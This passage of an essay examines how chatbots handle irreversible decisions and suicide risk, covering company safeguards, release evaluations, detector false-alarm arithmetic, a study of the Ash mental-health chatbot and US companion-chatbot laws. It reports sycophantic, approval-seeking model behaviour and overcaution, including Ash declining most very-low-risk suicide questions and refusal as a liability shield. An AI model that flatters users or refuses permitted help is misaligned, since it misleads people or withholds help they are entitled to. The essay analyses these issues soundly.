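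Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should behave and why, makes a similar distinction. When Claude works on its own, it should be especially careful before taking a destructive action, because pausing to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. When weighing a possible harm, it should consider, among other factors, whether the harm can be reversed. But if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

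Both companies' rules seem to favour something close to the third reply to the midnight message, but neither document gives a formula for how much delay to suggest or how hard to press. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice a researcher hoped for. It adds that in high-stakes cases a good adviser often has to challenge how the question is framed. Here the user has framed the choice as tonight or never, so the useful reply may be to ask why it has to be tonight.

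### Whether the training carries over

A written rule protects users only if the model follows it in situations its training did not cover. OpenAI intends the revised Model Spec to guide models in such situations. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the Spec states that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

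The experimental evidence from 2026 is mixed on how well alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on cases resembling the test improved scores on it, but not results in separate audits. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

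None of this research tested advice about irreversible decisions. But it suggests that training a chatbot on a thousand examples of midnight resignations may make it careful about resignations and little else, so that it still helps someone plan to stop taking lithium. Explaining to it why lost options matter looks more promising. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about the hard cases.

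### The autonomy objection

Adults are entitled to run their own lives, including by making permanent choices quickly and without explaining why. The user who asked for a letter at midnight didn't ask for advice, and they know their job, savings and history far better than a chatbot that has read a few paragraphs. Many good ventures begin in a mood that a cautious adviser would have wanted to wait out. A chatbot may also treat every enthusiasm of a user diagnosed with bipolar disorder as a symptom, which is humiliating and gives them a reason to stop confiding in it.

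A friend who always advises delay does limited damage because other friends disagree, but a chatbot gives the same push to everyone. If 1 in 1,000 of a billion weekly users asks about leaving a job, and the chatbot's caution stops one in ten of them from leaving, 100,000 people a week stay in their jobs because of it. Nobody voted for that, and most of those people would never know. The same push would apply to divorces, emigration and religious conversions. On this view, a company that adds a reversibility term has decided how settled other people's lives should be.

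I think this objection defeats any version in which the chatbot refuses, stalls or hides information to keep the user's options open. It is weaker against the third reply, which includes the letter. A user who has planned the move for a year can send the letter at once. The suggestion to wait a week, the question about the visa and the second opinion add to what the user knows and leave the decision to them. Waiting by mistake is also usually easier to undo than resigning by mistake, because the user may not get the job back.

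A chatbot trained on approval without a reversibility term also pushes a billion people in one direction, towards whatever they are already excited about. In the example, encouragement changed the behaviour of one user in five.

A second opinion also partly solves the problem of finding a mentor. If a million users a week raised a decision like this and a professional spent 20 minutes on each, the company would need more than 8,000 full-time staff. A sister or an old colleague costs the company nothing and knows things about the user that aren't in any transcript. However, some users have nobody to ask, and others have good reason not to ask their family.

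Even mild advice to wait leaves a bias toward inaction. Turner and colleagues' agents stopped finishing their tasks when the penalty was too large, and a chatbot could learn to answer every serious question with another question. That would harm people for whom waiting is the irreversible choice, such as someone in a violent home. Counting lost opportunities in the penalty helps, as with the expiring offer, but only if the chatbot recognises them. A developer can also limit the pressure to wait directly, for instance by having the chatbot raise its concern once and then help. To check the balance, the developer would need to ask people later whether they regret waiting as well as whether they regret acting.

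## Safeguards outside the engagement reward

A chatbot company would probably first dispute the sixth premise, that nothing else in training or deployment makes up for what engagement signals miss. A restaurant can judge its menu by whether customers return, even though return visits would never reveal a rare case of food poisoning, because temperature checks and hygiene inspections deal with that risk. Similarly, a chatbot company could use thumbs-up ratings to learn which explanations people like and rely on other parts of the system to handle danger.

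This is a strong argument. A safeguard that works from what the user writes can act before the harm, without waiting for feedback.

### From training to release

OpenAI has safeguards at most stages. It reported that more than 170 clinicians contributed to its October 2025 update, for example by writing ideal replies to people in distress and rating the model's answers. Training can then reward replies for following the clinicians' guidance, separately from whether users like them.

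Other safeguards work during the conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. Nick Turley wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applies to one message at a time. In May 2026, OpenAI added short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited period. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without these notes, so an A/B test of approval would give the company no reason to drop them.

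Evaluations can also stop a release. Before April 2025, the OpenAI tests that could do this mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. After withdrawing its sycophantic update, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

For users it believes may be under 18, OpenAI trains its models to avoid romantic role-play and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. It also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, but its announcement did not quantify the effect of these reminders. Reminders to sleep increased late-night use on a Chinese video platform, so the effect of break reminders needs testing.

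### Measured improvements

OpenAI said the October 2025 update reduced inadequate replies by 65 to 80%. It measured the change in three ways.

| OpenAI's October 2025 results | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
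| Automated score on hard cases, August's GPT-5 and then the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

All three measures improved, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is less certain. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of ratings, and two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. OpenAI also didn't say how common inadequate replies had been in real use, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning and each gets one relevant reply, about 52,500 would still get an inadequate one in the first case and 5,250 in the second.

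Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who formerly led safety research at OpenAI, warning that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them. This tendency is a good reason to want outside audits, although OpenAI has since published some unflattering results.

One set of tests uses simulated users who try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report from May, found that 91.3% of the new model's replies about self-harm followed the company's rules, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. A June update did better, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports another fall in August, from 96.7% to 90.1%, which means the share of replies that broke the rules tripled.

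OpenAI called the August fall statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies in tests with real users. That may have been reasonable, since the simulated cases are deliberately hard and are run without safeguards that surround the model in normal use. But a test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave results from real users more weight than a warning from another test, though this time those results measured bad replies rather than approval.

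OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in September on conversations where the danger is clear only from context, and fewer unnecessary refusals. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its latest models responded appropriately to clearly risky requests at least 98.6% of the time, while refusing fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. By June 2026, newer models were handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones had. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai, but other companies' apps built on the same models don't automatically get those instructions.

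Long conversations remain a weakness. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its models stayed over 95% reliable in them, and reported in May 2026 that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. But even a small failure rate adds up over many replies. If each reply in the August test had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one violation 88% of the time. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower. Ordinary conversations are also much easier than these tests.

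### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Detection is also difficult because imminent danger is rare. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is in imminent danger in a given week, and a detector flags 90% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would flag 9 of the 10 in danger and about 10,000 others, or roughly 1,100 false alarms for each person correctly flagged.

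At that rate, an automatic response has to be acceptable to the 1,100 people wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. Suppose a tenth of the people in danger would die without the response, and it prevents a tenth of those deaths. It then saves 0.01 lives per person correctly flagged, worth $141,000 at the US health department's value of $14.1 million per life. That is about $127 per person who gets the response.

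Switching to a more careful model, asking directly about suicide or showing a helpline number costs the user far less than $127. Sending the police, locking the account or telling a teenager's parents could cost the user much more, so a company should not do any of these because of the detector's output alone. OpenAI lets human reviewers refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

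Even a mild response like this one can do harm. If it raised each wrongly flagged person's risk of death by more than about 9 in a million, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Techdirt's opinion piece *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* points out that a generic hotline message can seem dismissive and may increase someone's distress. Offering the hotline number while continuing the conversation therefore seems safer than replacing the chatbot's reply with it.

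A second check reduces the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 8 true cases and 100 false ones remain per million users. With a billion users and five minutes per case, about 225 full-time staff could review these, compared with 21,000 after the first check alone. But two checks run on the same text often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is writing a suicide scene, and the second check also misses some people in danger.

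Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined such a safeguard in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. A fast classifier flags possible suicide or self-harm risk, and a slower language model checks the flag. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows crisis contacts. The chatbot also checks for danger independently.

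Another language model searched the conversations for signs of risk, and psychologists reviewed those that the classifier had missed, confirming signs of risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis contacts in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, which the chatbot recognised but the classifier missed. The classifier caught at most 85% of the risky conversations the search found, and the classifier and chatbot together caught about 99%.

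That is good evidence for using more than one layer. But the psychologists didn't review conversations that the search had missed, and the study didn't measure false alarms or what happened to users. If 1 in 100,000 people were in imminent danger, we would expect only 0.2 among 20,000. Ash's users are probably at higher risk, but the sample may still have contained very few people in imminent danger.

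Caution also had a drawback. In a separate test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them.

### What safeguards leave out

Safeguards limit what a chatbot can do to win approval, but training may still push it to seek approval within those limits. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 dangerous replies per million conversations, and the company's checks can detect 90 of them. Safety training removes those 90, and training on approval then doubles the other 10. Users are much safer with 20 dangerous replies than with the 100 they would get without the safeguards, but the company's tests detect none of those 20. The filter in Williams and colleagues' simulations left a similar gap.

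A defender of engagement training can argue that release tests apply to the finished model, however the company trained it. This is right for any harm the tests can detect, so the strength of the argument depends on how much they cover.

These safeguards cover only the dangers someone has listed. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its warning notes of 2026 deal with suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The audit of Ash left out delusions and mania. None of these safeguards is designed for someone about to put their savings into a friend's business. OpenAI's August model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and greater accuracy helps such people to some extent, but a chatbot can encourage a rash decision without stating anything false.

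Companies can add to the list, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance, but they often learn what to add from people who have already come to harm.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Several American states now require some of these safeguards. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, and to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

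Neither law restricts optimising for engagement, though an early version of California's bill would have. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that companies would have had to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". They would also have needed regular outside audits. The final law contains neither requirement.

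*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the laws Washington and Oregon passed in March 2026 as extending regulation to engagement optimisation. Their main limits protect minors. Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. The law excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, so it might not fully apply to products like ChatGPT. Oregon's law requires companies to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. These rules concern how chatbots treat minors, so a company could probably follow them and still release whichever version of its chatbot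 the most adults return to.

From July 2027, California will also require each company to report annually on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed users who were. The early version of the bill would have required companies to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed more about the chatbot's behaviour.

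In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The regulator can learn about internal practices through such an inquiry, but the inquiry does not itself require companies to change them.

### Damages as a price

Lawsuits could give companies a financial reason to prevent deaths that engagement signals don't capture. In an earlier example, a new chatbot version brought 28,000 additional visits from a million users in 28 days, while a 20% rise in the suicide rate caused about 1.5 additional deaths. If the company earns two cents per visit, the additional visits bring in $560. Even if a family had only a 1 in 100 chance of winning $14.1 million for each additional death, the expected damages would be about $211,500, far more than the $560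 gained.

Proving causation is harder. About 9.2 of the million users would die by suicide in those 28 days, and 7.7 of them would have died with the old version too, so the chance that the new version caused any particular death is about 17%. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone every family would lose and the company would pay nothing. A transcript can make one family's case much stronger, but it cannot reveal a small increase in risk spread over many users.

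Suppose courts instead made the company pay whenever a user who had discussed suicide with the chatbot later died. If all 9.2 users who died had discussed suicide with it, making the chatbot as safe as the old version would avoid only 1.5 of the payments. Refusing to discuss suicide could avoid nearly all of them, even if it left more people without help. The Techdirt piece warns that the threat of liability could lead companies to withdraw from conversations about mental health.

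Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making companies pay for conduct that a court can check, such as failing to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. California lets a person injured by a violation recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a death is valued at $14.1 million, $1,000 is the right amount for a violation that raises someone's risk of dying by about 7 in 100,000, provided every such violation leads to a claim. But many users would never know that a company had broken the law.

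Only the attorney general can enforce New York's AI companion law, which carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. If that limit applies once per day, a full year of violations costs at most about $5.5 million, less than half the value the health department assigns to one life. More states are letting people sue, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the right to sue for fixed damages among the year's main trends.

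Legal penalties for specific conduct cover only the conduct that lawmakers have described, mostly failures to protect minors or people at risk of suicide. A user who lost their savings or marriage after bad advice would usually have to rely on general negligence or product law, and prove that the loss would not have happened without the advice.
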